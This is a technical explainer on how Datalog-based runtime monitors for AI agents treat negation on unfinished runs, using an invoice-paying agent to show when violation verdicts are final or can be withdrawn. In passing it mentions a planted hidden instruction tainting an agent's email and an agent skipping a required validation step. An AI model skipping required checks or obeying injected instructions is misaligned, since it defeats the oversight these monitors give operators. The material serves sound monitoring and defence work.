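# Negation in rules over unfinished agent runs: when a violation verdict is final and when it can change

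## Agent runs, rules and the meaning of "not"

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are software functions for jobs such as reading a file, sending an email or paying an invoice. The model chooses a tool and its arguments, receives the result, and repeats this until the task is finished. Models make mistakes, and some follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. Operators therefore often run a monitor alongside the agent, a separate program that records the agent's steps and checks them against rules.

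Many of these rules concern something missing, such as a payment without an approval. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous-driving task in which an agent estimated how the camera had moved and used the estimate to mark the moving objects in a video. The rules required the agent to validate the estimate before using it. The agent violated them by skipping the validation, although each tool call it made looked harmless.

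An auditor can search the whole log of such a run after it ends and be certain that the step is absent. A monitor that works during the run has only the log so far, and the missing step may happen next. Datalog, a rule language in which some agent monitors state their policies, treats whatever is missing from the record as false. This is usually what rule writers want for a finished run, but on an unfinished run it can produce verdicts that the next event reverses.

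### From events to facts

An event is one recorded step of a run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a study of recorded runs, treats user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results as events. The monitors in that study use only these events, since the model's internal reasoning is not recorded. A trace is the full sequence of events of a finished run. While the agent works, the monitor has only a prefix, the events so far. An extension of a prefix is any sequence of later events that could follow it. A prefix normally has many extensions, and the monitor cannot tell which one the agent will produce.

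The example from here on is a short run by an accounting agent, the invoice run. It has eight events.

| Event | What happens | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user asks the agent to pay invoices A and B | request(1, A), request(1, B) |
| 2 | A manager approves A | approve(2, A) |
| 3 | The agent pays A | pay(3, A) |
| 4 | The agent pays B | pay(4, B) |
| 5 | The agent files the receipt for A | receipt(5, A) |
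| 6 | The manager approves B | approve(6, B) |
| 7 | The manager revokes the approval of A | revoke(7, A) |
| 8 | The run ends | end(8) |

The right-hand column holds the same run as facts, the form a Datalog engine works on. In pay(4, B), "pay" is a predicate, 4 is the event's position in the run, and B is the invoice. Software can do this translation mechanically because a tool call already has a name and arguments. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) does it in FORGE, a monitor that checks an agent's actions against a Datalog policy before they take effect. The group first posted the work in February 2026 as PCAS, short for Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also turns an execution trace into a Datalog program, with the observations as facts and the policy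 as rules.

Numbering the events is enough for the invoice run because it has only one agent. When several agents work at once, there may be no meaningful single order, so Palumbo and colleagues record only which events came before others and may have influenced them.

### Datalog rules

Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca (1989), in *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog*, define Datalog as a database query language based on logic programming. A program consists of facts and of rules for deriving more facts. Here is a rule:

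```
approved(X) :- approve(J, X).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". Invoice X counts as approved if some event J approves X. The part on the left is the head of the rule and the part on the right is its body. In the invoice examples A and B are the names of the two invoices, while I, J, K and X are variables. (A real engine would want the names in quotation marks or in lower case.)

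To evaluate a program, the engine starts with the given facts and looks for every way of filling in the variables that makes a rule's body true. It adds the corresponding heads to its set of facts, then goes through the rules again with the larger set. When a pass adds nothing new, the engine has reached a fixpoint, and the set at that point is the program's result. The rule above needs one productive pass. Rules that refer to themselves can need many more, as with this pair, which follows a policy from FORGE in slightly different notation:

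```
tainted(E) :- untrusted(E).
tainted(E) :- depends_on(E, D), tainted(D).
```

In Palumbo and colleagues' example, event v3 returns an outside document containing a hidden instruction, and event v6 is an email that depends on v3. The first pass derives tainted(v3), the second derives tainted(v6), and the third derives nothing new.

In a program without "not", adding facts can only add conclusions, so no later event will remove tainted(v6). But the textbook chapter *Negation in Datalog* points out that plain Datalog, which has no "not", cannot express even the difference between two tables. Listing the invoices that were paid but not approved requires such a difference, so a rule about missing approvals needs "not".

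### What an engine does with "not"

The usual reading of "not" in databases goes back to Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). Its example is a small table with four teachers, three students and four entries showing who teaches whom. Two of the teachers have an entry for a particular student, so the natural answer to "Which teachers do not teach this student?" is the other two. Under ordinary logic, the query returns nobody, because the table contains no statement that any teacher does *not* teach a student. Getting the natural answer would require adding eight negative entries to the four positive ones, and in a realistic database the negative entries would far outnumber the positive ones.

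Reiter's remedy is to leave them out and adopt the closed-world assumption: whatever the engine cannot derive from the facts and rules is false. Applied to the invoice run after event 4, a query for an approval of B comes out like this:

```
?- approved(B).      % not derivable, therefore false
```

Reiter attached a condition to the assumption, and it matters for monitors. Leaving out the negative facts "presumes total knowledge about the domain", so anyone who did not know whether a certain teacher taught a certain student could not leave them out. An airline's timetable meets the condition because the airline lists all its flights. A monitor's record meets it for events up to the present if the recording has no gaps, which Li and colleagues explicitly assume for theirs. The record does not meet it for future events.

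Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, supplied the matching inference rule. An engine may conclude "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. The condition can then stand in the body of a rule:

```
unapproved(X) :- request(I, X), not approved(X).
```

After event 4 the only way to prove approved(B) is to find an approve fact for B. There is none, the proof fails, and so "not approved(B)" succeeds. Clark showed that conclusions of this kind follow from a "completed" version of the database, in which each "if" becomes "if and only if". An invoice is then approved if and only if the record contains an event that approves it. (The helper predicate "approved" has a technical purpose as well. Datalog requires every variable under a "not" to occur in a positive condition of the same body, and the J in "not approve(J, X)" would not.)

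A conclusion that rests on a failed proof may later have to be withdrawn. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* gives the example of a program for choosing holidays that infers a resort is away from the beach unless a user has stated otherwise. Once a user adds the fact that the resort is on a beach, the program can no longer draw that conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic.

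If the engine tested "not approved(X)" before it had derived any approvals, every invoice would look unapproved. Stratified negation prevents this by assigning each predicate to a level and finishing each level before starting the next. The programmer, or more often the engine, assigns the levels. The predicate in a rule's head must be on a level at least as high as those the rule uses positively, and strictly higher than those it negates. In the code above, "approved" can be on level 1 and "unapproved" on level 2, so the engine derives all the approvals before it looks for unapproved invoices.

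Some programs admit no such levels:

```
hold(X)    :- request(I, X), not release(X).
release(X) :- request(I, X), not hold(X).
```

Each predicate would have to come strictly before the other. The two rules allow two results for any invoice, one with a hold and one with a release, and nothing in the program favours either. The even shorter program "p :- not p" has no fixpoint. *Negation in Datalog* gives a simple test using a graph with an arrow from each derived predicate to every predicate whose rules use it, where the arrows that come from a "not" are marked. The program has a stratification exactly when no cycle contains a marked arrow. If several assignments of levels are possible, they all produce the same result.

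Stratification orders predicates, which guarantees that the engine has collected every approval in the prefix before it applies "not approved". The guarantee does not cover an approval that comes two events later, because stratification does not order the events in a run.

### P1, P2 and P3

The test cases are three policies for the accounting agent. Under P1, a paid invoice with no approval in the record is a violation. Under P2, a paid invoice with no filed receipt is a violation. P3 is like P1, except that a revoked approval does not count.

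```
% P1
approved(X)   :- approve(J, X).
violation(X)  :- pay(I, X), not approved(X).

% P2
filed(X)      :- receipt(J, X).
violation(X)  :- pay(I, X), not filed(X).

% P3
revoked(J, X) :- approve(J, X), revoke(K, X), J < K.
standing(X)   :- approve(J, X), not revoked(J, X).
violation(X)  :- pay(I, X), not standing(X).
```

The three are separate programs, so their violations are kept apart. In P3, a revocation applies only to earlier approvals, so a manager can revoke an approval and later grant a new one. P3 has two negations and needs three levels. All three programs are stratified.

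P1 to P3 cannot be checked from the payment alone, because each depends on whether some other event is in the record. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* distinguishes "action-local" policies, which depend only on the current call, from policies that depend on the history of the run. A cap on the amount of a payment would be action-local.

For P1 after event 4, the prefix contains the two requests along with approve(2, A), pay(3, A) and pay(4, B). On level 1, the engine derives only approved(A). On level 2, it finds two payments. The condition "not approved(A)" fails, but "not approved(B)" succeeds, so the engine derives violation(B).

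When the same program runs after event 6, the prefix also contains receipt(5, A), which P1 does not use, and approve(6, B). Level 1 yields approved(A) and approved(B). On level 2, the negated condition fails for both payments, so the engine derives no violation.

```
after event 4:   approved(A)                 violation(B)
after event 6:   approved(A), approved(B)    no violation
```

The engine was correct both times. Each new event creates a new set of facts, so the engine worked on two different sets. A stratified program has exactly one result on any finite set of facts, and the engine computed that result for each set. Palumbo and colleagues give this uniqueness as one of their reasons for choosing Datalog.

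P1 as written never compares I with J, so an approval at any point in the run satisfies it, even one that comes after the agent has paid B. That suits a company that accepts a manager's signature after the fact. But the company may well have wanted to prevent payment before approval, which is why the first verdict may still seem right. In that case P1 is the wrong rule, and the engine cannot correct it.

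After event 4, the engine had established that events 1 to 4 contain no approval of B. A reader who takes violation(B) to mean that B never receives an approval is mistaking "not recorded yet" for "never". That reader is applying the closed-world assumption to the rest of the run, which nobody fully knows.

### Three questions about a run

Part of the confusion arises because people can use the word "violation" to answer three different questions. For invoice B under P1, the answers differ.

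| Question | Record to consult | Answer for invoice B |
|---|---|---|
| May this candidate action proceed? | Events 1 to 3 plus the requested payment of B | No, there is no approval |
| Has the run broken the rule so far? | The current prefix | Yes after event 4, no after event 6 |
| Will the finished run have broken the rule? | The full trace, events 1 to 8 | No |

A candidate action is a tool call that the agent has requested and the monitor has not yet released. The question whether it may proceed concerns one moment. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, handles it by adding the requested call to the history and permitting the call only if the result is a valid prefix of some sequence that the policy allows. If the accounting department puts P1 in front of the payment tool, the payment of B has to wait at event 4. The later approval does not make that decision wrong, because at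 the time there was no approval. (In the invoice run the payment went through, so the monitor there was only watching.)

The answer to whether a run has broken a rule so far can change as the run continues. The monitor can check again after every event, and for P1 the answer went from yes to no within two events. A dashboard that displays the current result of P1 shows whether the run has broken the rule so far, regardless of the dashboard's heading.

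An auditor normally cares about the outcome of the finished run. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for verifying traces, includes such checks, for example whether the agent ever called a file-reading tool. The agent passes that check as soon as it makes one such call. Until then, the check stays undecided unless the run ends or something rules out a later call.

Li and colleagues' monitor handles these cases separately. During the run, it blocks the pending call if a prohibition or precondition fails. For a requirement that depends on a later step, it gives a verdict when the run ends. This division is sensible, but someone must first recognise which kind of requirement each rule expresses, because Datalog's syntax does not show it. The same two lines of code for P1 could express a precondition for paying or a condition on the books at the end of the day.

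FORGE shows that the issue is a live one. Palumbo and colleagues adopt the closed-world reading outright, treating every fact that the engine cannot derive as false, and they illustrate negation with a rule of the same shape as P1:

```
Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

The case studies contain more rules of this kind. One rule withholds project data from a client if the record contains no approval from a vice-president. Another stops an airline agent from booking a flight that the customer has not confirmed. A third prevents a coding agent from publishing its changes while any edit lacks a passing security scan.

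In FORGE these conditions guard candidate actions, and for that purpose the closed-world reading is sound as long as the record is complete up to the moment of the call. But whether a condition holds can change during a run. In the coding example, the monitor blocks the agent's first attempt to publish because no scan covers its edit. The agent then runs the scan, fixes a security hole the scan finds, scans again and publishes. "This edit has no passing scan" was true at the first attempt and false at the second. If an engineer copied that condition from the blocking rule into a rule that writes violations to an incident log, the log would record a violation as soon as the agent made an edit, before it could run the scan.

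## Finding the rules whose verdicts can change

A reviewer who takes over a few dozen monitoring rules needs to know which ones can report violations that later disappear. The scan condition in the coding example behaves this way, since a violation appears with every edit and disappears when the scan passes. To sort the rules, the reviewer first counts the negations in each one, then checks how the negated conditions treat event numbers, and finally replays recorded runs to catch anything missed in reading the rules. These steps are easier to follow with the complete verdicts for the invoice run at hand.

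### The verdicts after every event

Each row gives the invoices for which the engine derives a violation when the prefix ends with that event.

| Event | What happens | P1: no approval | P2: no receipt | P3: no standing approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request to pay A and B | none | none | none |
| 2 | Approve A | none | none | none |
| 3 | Pay A | none | A | none |
| 4 | Pay B | B | A, B | B |
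| 5 | File receipt for A | B | B | B |
| 6 | Approve B | none | B | none |
| 7 | Revoke approval of A | none | B | A |
| 8 | End of run | none | B | A |

If the monitor had sent an alert whenever a violation first appeared, it would have sent five, and three of them (B under P1, A under P2 and B under P3) would have been wrong about the finished run. The opposite change also happened under P3, where invoice A had a valid approval when the agent paid it at event 3 but became a violation four events later.

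The table shows only what happened in one run. B stays in the P2 column to the end, but that verdict was not final, because a receipt for B at event 8 would have removed it.

### Does a violation stand, and does a clean result stand?

Two things can go wrong with an early verdict: a reported violation can disappear, or an invoice that looked fine can become a violation. A rule may be safe against one and not the other. This rule catches invoices that the agent pays twice:

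```
violation(X) :- pay(I, X), pay(J, X), I < J.
```

If the agent pays invoice A a second time, the engine derives violation(A), and no later event can undo it because both payments stay in the record. Zinn, Green and Ludäscher (2012) note in *Win-Move is Coordination-Free (Sometimes)* that all programs without negation are monotone in this way, so a violation reported by a rule without "not" is final. A verdict of no violation can still change, since the agent could pay any invoice again at the next event.

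P1's violations, by contrast, can disappear. But once the record contains an approval of A, no later event can make A a violation, because P1 ignores revocations.

| Rule | Does a reported violation stand? | Does a clean result for one invoice stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid twice | Yes | Not before the run ends |
| P1 | No | Yes, once someone has approved the invoice |
| P2 | No | Yes, once the agent has filed the receipt |
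| P3 | No | Not before the run ends |

When we check all invoices rather than one, an empty list of violations is not final under any of the four rules while the agent can still pay invoices.

A rule is monotone in the trace if adding events never removes a violation it has reported. New events can still add violations to an empty list, and whether they contradict it depends on how people read it. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) gives the example of three voters choosing between two candidates, where the result field is blank after one vote for each. If the blank means "no majority yet", the third ballot only adds to it, but if it means "no winner", the third ballot contradicts it. A monitor's empty list should mean "no violations yet" until the run ends.

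### Counting negations

Whether a rule is monotone in the trace often shows in its text. The reviewer starts at "violation" and follows the rules back to each recorded relation, meaning each predicate that comes straight from events, such as pay or approve. On every path, the reviewer counts how often the path passes through a "not". For P3 there are four paths:

```
violation <- pay                                       0
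violation <- not standing <- approve                   1
violation <- not standing <- not revoked <- approve    2
violation <- not standing <- not revoked <- revoke     2
```

If every path from a relation has an even number of negations, new facts in that relation can only add violations. If every path has an odd number, new facts can only remove them. If a relation has both kinds of path, new facts in it may add or remove violations, so the verdict may change repeatedly as they arrive.

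| Rule | Even count only | Odd count only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid twice | pay | | |
| P1 | pay | approve | |
| P2 | pay | receipt | |
| P3 | pay, revoke | | approve |

A rule with entries only in the "even" column is monotone in the trace, as long as the record never loses facts. A rule with an entry in any other column needs further checking.

As facts are added, a predicate defined without "not" can hold in more cases but never in fewer. Putting a "not" in front of it reverses that direction, and a second "not" restores it. If a path from the recorded facts to a violation has an even number of negations, the reversals cancel out, so adding facts can never remove a violation through that path.

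Software can count the negations. *On Signings and the Well-Founded Semantics* (Maher 2021), which builds on definitions by the logician Kenneth Kunen, uses a graph whose edges carry +1 for an ordinary condition and −1 for a negated one. The product of the signs along a path is +1 if the path has an even number of negations and −1 if it has an odd number. A program is "strict" if no predicate depends on another through both kinds of path. To look for a consistent set of signs, the algorithm gives one predicate a sign, passes signs along the edges to its neighbours, and stops if some predicate would need both signs. For P3 it stops at "approve". The running time grows linearly with the size of the program, so a team can run the check on every change to its rules.

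The count is conservative, so it can warn of changes that cannot happen. In P3, a new approval cannot create a violation, but the count warns that it might because "approve" has both an odd and an even path. The even path leads through revoked(J, X), where J is the number of the new approval itself, so at worst the new approval is already revoked and changes nothing. P3 is still unstable, because approvals can remove violations and revocations can add them.

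The false warning comes from using "approve" twice. *On The Reasonable Effectiveness of Relational Diagrams* (2024), a study of how query languages express the same pattern, contains a proof about programs without comparisons in which each recorded relation occurs only once. In those programs, the sign agrees exactly with what added facts can do. The same proof shows why rule writers cannot always avoid repetition. For example, adding an invoice to the list can only add answers to a query for the invoices that carry every required signature. But Datalog's condition on variables under a "not" forces the helper rule for "some signature is missing" to mention the invoice list again, so the list has both an even and an odd path.

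Sometimes the mixed count is right. Imagine a company that wants exactly one approval per payment:

```
violation(X) :- pay(I, X), not approved(X).
violation(X) :- approve(J, X), approve(K, X), J < K.
```

"Approve" has an odd path through the first line and an even path through the second. Paying B at event 4 makes B a violation. The approval at event 6 clears the violation, and a second approval would restore it. The count alone does not distinguish this rule from P3, so someone has to read both rules.

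### New events bring new numbers

Counting negations treats all new facts alike, including those that could never arrive during a run. For example, once event 4 is over, nothing more can happen at that event. If a rule negates only facts about past events, its violations should be final even if the number of negations is odd.

Consider a rule against payments without a purchase-order number. The payment tool has an optional field for that number, and the monitor turns a filled field into a fact with the same event number as the payment:

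```
violation(I, X) :- pay(I, X), not order_ref(I, X).
```

"Order_ref" has an odd count. But if event 4 left the field empty, the violation at event 4 remains even after a later payment with the field filled, because that payment produces order_ref(9, B), not order_ref(4, B).

Ameloot, Ketsman and colleagues (2016), in *Weaker Forms of Monotonicity for Declarative Networking*, supply the general theory. Their subject is distributed databases, where the CALM theorem (which returns with late events) connects monotonicity to computing without coordination. They write Q(I) for the result of a query Q on a set of facts I, and they call Q *domain-distinct-monotone* if

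```
Q(I) ⊆ Q(I ∪ J)
```

for every I and every J in which each fact contains at least one value that does not occur in I. Ordinary monotonicity demands the same for every J whatever. In a trace with numbered events, each appended fact contains a new value, its event number. So a domain-distinct-monotone rule never loses a violation when the run continues. (The monitor should keep event numbers apart from other numbers, for example by writing e5. Otherwise an earlier payment of 5 dollars means that the value 5 is no longer new.)

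A simple syntactic test identifies a large class of such rules. A Datalog program is *semi-positive* if it applies "not" only to recorded relations and never to derived predicates. Ameloot and colleagues show that every semi-positive program is domain-distinct-monotone. When the engine derives a violation from I, all variables under a "not" already have values from I, so a fact with a value from outside I cannot match the negated condition. Zinn (2012), in *Weak Forms of Monotonicity and Coordination-Freeness*, proves the same result by replacing each "not R" with a table of the missing R facts, built from the values in use, which leaves the program with no negation. A fact with a new value removes nothing from these tables, because none of them contained that value, so no conclusion is lost.

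P1 fails the test because it negates "approved", which is a derived predicate. The recorded fact approve(6, B) contains the new number 6, but the derived fact approved(B) does not, since the helper rule drops J. The next rule therefore receives a new fact about B that contains no new value. Zinn gives a smaller example of the same failure, a query that returns "yes" if a graph has a path of length one but none of length two. With a single edge from a to b, the answer is "yes". Adding an edge from b to a new node c changes the answer to "no", although the added fact contains a new value.

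The condition on variables that made P1 need its helper is useful to a reviewer because it ensures that when "not" comes directly before a numbered relation, the event number comes from an event already in the prefix. To express "no approval at any time", the rule writer needs a helper that hides the number. Some engines also accept a wildcard, as in "not approve(_, X)", which is shorthand for the same helper and just as unstable.

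For a verdict to be final, the rule has to fix the event number of the negated event, and keeping another event's number in the verdict is not enough. For example, a rule for the coding agent could report each edit E that lacks a passing scan. E is an event number, but the scan has its own number, which a helper such as scanned(E) hides.

Arithmetic can also undo the guarantee. A rule might demand a receipt in the very next event after a payment:

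```
violation(I, X) :- pay(I, X), J = I + 1, not receipt(J, X).
```

Here the engine computes J instead of finding it in the record. After event 3 it looks for receipt(4, A), an event that has not happened, and reports A too early.

Facts without event numbers cause trouble in a less visible way. Suppose that the monitor copies the list of managers from the staff directory, and a rule reports approvals signed by anyone else:

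```
violation(J, X) :- approve(J, X), signed(J, U), not manager(U).
```

The rule is semi-positive. If Dana signs something and the company then promotes Dana during the run, the monitor adds manager(dana). This fact contains no new value, and the earlier violation disappears. A fact with no arguments, such as a flag for emergency mode, can never contain a new value. Ameloot and colleagues handle such flags by assuming that they are set before the computation starts and judging monotonicity only for the facts that come later. In a monitor, someone has to make sure that the flags are set before the run starts. Demotions are worse, because even rules without "not" can lose violations if the monitor deletes manager(dana). The deletion breaks the assumption, used so far, that the record only grows.

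A rule can also fail the domain-distinct test and still be stable during a run. Suppose a rule reports a payment unless an approval with a smaller event number exists. If a record contains only pay(4, B), adding approve(2, B) would remove the violation. The rule fails the test because 2 is a new value in that record and the test does not take the order of event numbers into account. If events arrive in order, this addition cannot happen during a run, because each new event number is larger than all earlier ones. One of the later repairs relies on this rule.

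Even for unstable rules, the theory narrows down which events to watch. Ameloot and colleagues define a weaker property that concerns only new facts whose values are all new. Stratified programs have this property if the positive conditions in each rule are connected through shared variables, with an exception for the last level, and every predicate has at least one argument. P1 to P3 meet these conditions, so an event about a new invoice C cannot clear B. This guarantee no longer holds if a rule makes an exception for an emergency declared anywhere in the run, because a single event that mentions no invoice can then clear every invoice.

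### Can the answer for a given moment still change?

The checks so far classify a rule for all runs at once. A monitor could also check, during a run, whether the answers for one particular time are already final. *Stream Reasoning in Temporal Datalog* (Ronca, Kaminski and colleagues, 2017) calls this the definitive time point problem. The paper's language has no "not", but its rules can refer to other times, such as t + 1 or t − 2.

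An instance consists of a query Q, a history D of everything recorded up to time t_in, and a time t_out that is no later than t_in. The time t_out is definitive if

```
Q(D, t_out) = Q(D ∪ U, t_out)    for every U
```

where Q(D, t_out) stands for the answers that concern time t_out, and U is any set of facts dated after t_in.

The example concerns wind turbines. Two high temperature readings in a row switch on a device's cooling, and a third shuts the device down. The rules then date the malfunction back to the first of the three readings. An invalid reading counts as a malfunction at once. Suppose the history contains a single reading, taken at time 0. If it is high, the engine derives no malfunction for time 0, but high readings at times 1 and 2 would add one, so time 0 is not definitive. If it is invalid, the engine has already derived a malfunction, the only possible answer, so time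 0 is definitive. If it is low, time 0 is also definitive, with no malfunction, because no later reading can change what the sensor measured at time 0.

Because the language has no negation, a malfunction that the engine has derived will stand whatever happens in the rest of the run. If the engine has not derived a malfunction, the problem is to determine whether it could still derive one later.

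Ronca and colleagues need to test only one of the infinitely many possible futures. They construct a "critical update" that contains every possible fact about every known object and about one new object that stands for all others, and they add rules that carry these facts forward forever. If this future adds no answer for t_out, no other future will, because the engine cannot derive more answers from fewer facts.

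The problem is PSPACE-complete in data complexity, which means the query is fixed and the history grows. Numbers are assumed here to be written in unary, so the number 50 takes up 50 symbols. The memory needed grows polynomially with the history, but no polynomial-time method is known. Evaluating a query in this language is just as hard. For nonrecursive queries, the problem can be solved in polynomial time if each rule has at most one time variable and any time variable in the body also appears in the head. It is then enough to check a stretch of the future no longer than the number of rules times the largest time shift in any rule. The turbine query has five rules and a largest shift of 2, so the bound is 10 steps past time 0, although two steps are enough. The restriction is mild for sensor data, but it excludes the double-payment rule, which compares two arbitrary event numbers.

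When a rule contains "not", checking one maximal future no longer covers the others. Under P1, a future in which everything happens includes an approval for every invoice, so checking it would miss payments that might go unapproved. If no relation in the rule has both even-count and odd-count paths, the reviewer can use the negation count to choose two futures instead. To see whether a reported violation can disappear, the reviewer imagines a future with every possible fact of the odd-count relations and no further facts of the even-count ones. For P1 after event 4, that means approvals and no further payments, which clears B. To see whether a new violation can appear, the reviewer does the reverse and finds that some invoice C could be paid without approval.

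### No complete test exists

Ameloot and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every rule in Datalog with negation, whether the rule is monotone, even with only two levels. Their proof also covers domain-distinct monotonicity. It starts from the known result that no program can decide, for every two Datalog programs without negation, whether the second always derives everything that the first does. They build a third program from these two, which outputs whatever the first derives and the second does not. They also add a kind of fact whose presence empties the output.

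If the second program always covers the first, the output is empty on every input, and the combined program is trivially monotone. Otherwise, some input produces an output that disappears when the switch is added, so the combined program is not monotone. A test for monotonicity would therefore decide whether the second program always covers the first, which is undecidable. This rules out a complete test for rules in general, but the argument needs recursive programs, so it does not rule out a complete test for rules as simple as P1 to P3.

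Rule writers also cannot expect to rewrite every monotone rule without "not". *Positive First-order Logic on Words and Graphs* (2022) shows that some monotone first-order properties of finite words, which are sequences of labelled positions much like a trace, have no negation-free formula. Roger Lyndon's theorem that every first-order formula monotone in a predicate is equivalent to one that never negates that predicate holds in classical logic, which allows infinite structures, but fails on finite words. Moreau (2024), in *Positive and monotone fragments of FO and LTL*, finds a counterexample with a single label and proves that no counterexample can be expressed using only two variables and the order of positions.

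A property is monotone here if adding labels to existing positions in a word, without changing the word's length, never makes the property go from true to false. For rules that a finite automaton can check, monotonicity is decidable. Moreau gives the complexity as NL-complete for deterministic automata, and therefore solvable in polynomial time, and PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic ones. For a monitor, adding labels corresponds to learning more about events already in the record, such as who signed an approval. This kind of monotonicity doesn't cover what happens when the run continues and new events are added.

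### Replaying recorded runs

After reading the rules, the reviewer still has a group with odd or mixed counts, and replay shows which of them actually change their verdicts in practice. The script evaluates each rule on every prefix of a recorded run and compares each result with the one before:

```
previous := {}
for n = 1 to length of trace:
    current := violations(rule, events 1..n)
    log  current - previous   as "new at n"
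    log  previous - current   as "withdrawn at n"
    previous := current
```

For the invoice run the log reads:

```
P1   B   new at 4   withdrawn at 6
P2   A   new at 3   withdrawn at 5
P2   B   new at 4
P3   B   new at 4   withdrawn at 6
P3   A   new at 7
```

A single "withdrawn" entry proves that the rule is not monotone in the trace, because the rule was violated on one prefix but not on a longer one. The log also shows how many events passed between the violation entry and the withdrawal, which is how long a premature alert would have stood.

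A log with no withdrawn violations doesn't show that a rule's violation verdicts are final. In a company where managers always approve invoices before the agent pays them, P1 never reports a violation, so there is none to withdraw. If the recorded runs all stop soon after payment, P1 may report violations that later events would have cleared. In either case, the log could cover thousands of runs without containing a withdrawal.

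Whenever the engine reports a violation, the script can append an invented event for the same invoice, such as approve(9, B), whose kind has an odd negation count, and then evaluate the rule again. If the violation disappears, the reviewer has found an unstable verdict that the recorded runs did not reveal. Someone who knows the system then has to judge whether such an event could really occur. A rule that demands two approvals may need more than one invented event, so the script should also try short sequences.

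The test should append whole events, because one event can produce several facts, as the request for A and B did. Ameloot and colleagues show that testing one fact at a time can mislead. For any number i, there are queries that keep all their results whenever up to i facts with new values are added, but can lose some when i + 1 such facts are added.

The replay has to use the facts as they stood at the time of each event. If the script loads today's list of managers, it treats Dana as a manager from the first event, and the log omits the violation that was withdrawn when Dana was promoted. If a correct replay shows a withdrawal for a rule that seemed stable when read, the reviewer should first look for a fact that reached the monitor without an event number, or for a deleted fact.

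## Choosing what a monitor may report during a run

A rule can be useful even if it withdraws some of its violations. P2 reports invoice A at event 3 and withdraws the report at event 5. Between those events, an accountant may well want to know that a receipt is missing. But if the monitor can report only "violation" or "no violation", the accountant cannot tell whether later events could change the verdict. Researchers in runtime verification, the checking of running systems against formal rules, have therefore proposed monitors with three or four possible verdicts.

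### True, false and inconclusive

Much of this work uses linear-time temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For invoice B, P1 becomes:

```
eventually pay_B  →  eventually approve_B
```

If the agent pays B at some point, someone must approve B at some point, before or after the payment. LTL formulas are normally true or false of infinite traces, and a monitor only ever has a finite prefix. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, close this gap with LTL3, which keeps the formulas of LTL but gives them three values. For a prefix u and a formula φ, the value is

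```
true           if φ holds on uw for every infinite continuation w
false          if φ fails on uw for every infinite continuation w
inconclusive   otherwise
```

For P1 and invoice B, the value is inconclusive up to event 5 and true from event 6, when the approval arrives.

Bauer and colleagues illustrate the definition with a common bug in C++ programs, in which a program starts a thread before setting up the objects the thread needs. The rule is "no spawn until init", where "spawn" starts a thread and "init" completes the setup. Until one of these happens, the monitor reports "inconclusive". If spawn comes first, the rule is false, and if init comes first, it is true. Later events cannot change either verdict, so the monitor can stop. With only two values, the monitor would have to report true or false before either event, and a user could not distinguish "true for good" from "no problem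 yet".

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart later turned this into two requirements in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008). *Impartiality* means a monitor never reports true or false while some continuation would lead to a different result. *Anticipation* means it reports true or false as soon as every continuation would lead to the same result. No two-valued monitor can be impartial, because it has to choose a value even when the outcome is open. The Datalog engine was not impartial when it reported violation(B) under P1 at event 4, if its output is read as a verdict on the finished run.

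### The same definition for a Datalog rule

The definition carries over to Datalog with little change. Let F be the facts of the prefix, G the facts that an extension adds, and V(F) the invoices for which the engine derives a violation from F. An extension is admissible if it could really follow the prefix, and the empty extension, with no further events, always counts. For an invoice x:

```
final violation      x ∈ V(F ∪ G)  for every admissible G
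final clean result   x ∉ V(F ∪ G)  for every admissible G
inconclusive         otherwise
```

A second payment of A violates the rule against paying twice, and that verdict is final. P1 gives no final violation for B at event 4 because one admissible extension contains approve(6, B). After event 8 the run is over, so only the empty extension remains and every verdict is final.

It is safer to treat too many extensions as admissible than too few, because a verdict that is the same under a set of extensions is also the same under any subset. A reviewer who wrongly rules out an event may get a "final" verdict that the event later reverses. Reviewers should therefore exclude only events that the software prevents. For example, a manager can approve an invoice twice even if company policy forbids it, so that event should not be excluded.

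Including the empty extension makes this definition slightly stricter than LTL3, whose verdicts depend only on complete traces. Suppose the accounting software refuses to close a run while a receipt is missing. Every finished run then satisfies P2, so B would count as clean at event 4 under a definition based on finished runs alone, although its receipt is still missing. The definition above gives "inconclusive", because B violates P2 now but will satisfy it by the end.

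Three values prevent premature verdicts, but they also hide changes that an operator needs to see. Under P1, invoice B is inconclusive both at event 3, before the agent has paid it, and at event 4, when the agent has paid it without approval. A dashboard with three values would show no change at event 4, when someone should start looking for an approval.

### Two ways to split "inconclusive"

In the 2008 paper, Bauer and colleagues define RV-LTL, which replaces LTL3's "inconclusive" with two values, "presumably true" and "presumably false". RV-LTL keeps LTL3's answer when it is true or false. Otherwise, it evaluates the formula on the prefix as if the trace ended there and adds "presumably" to the result.

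The main example is the rule that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement. LTL3 gives "inconclusive" on every prefix, because some infinite continuations satisfy the rule and others break it. RV-LTL gives "presumably true" if the system has acknowledged all requests so far and "presumably false" if one is still waiting. P2, which requires that every payment eventually receive a receipt, behaves similarly. The next section covers how to recognise in advance the rules for which LTL3 always gives "inconclusive".

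The word "presumably" is misleading, because the definition doesn't measure how likely an outcome is. If a company's managers sign nearly every invoice an hour after payment, P1 is "presumably false" for that hour on nearly every invoice, and nearly always true in the end. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) repeats an older criticism using the example of a light that alternates between on and off forever, with the rule that it must be on infinitely often. Anyone watching would expect the rule to hold, but RV-LTL switches between "presumably true" and "presumably false" each time the light changes, because the result depends on the last observation.

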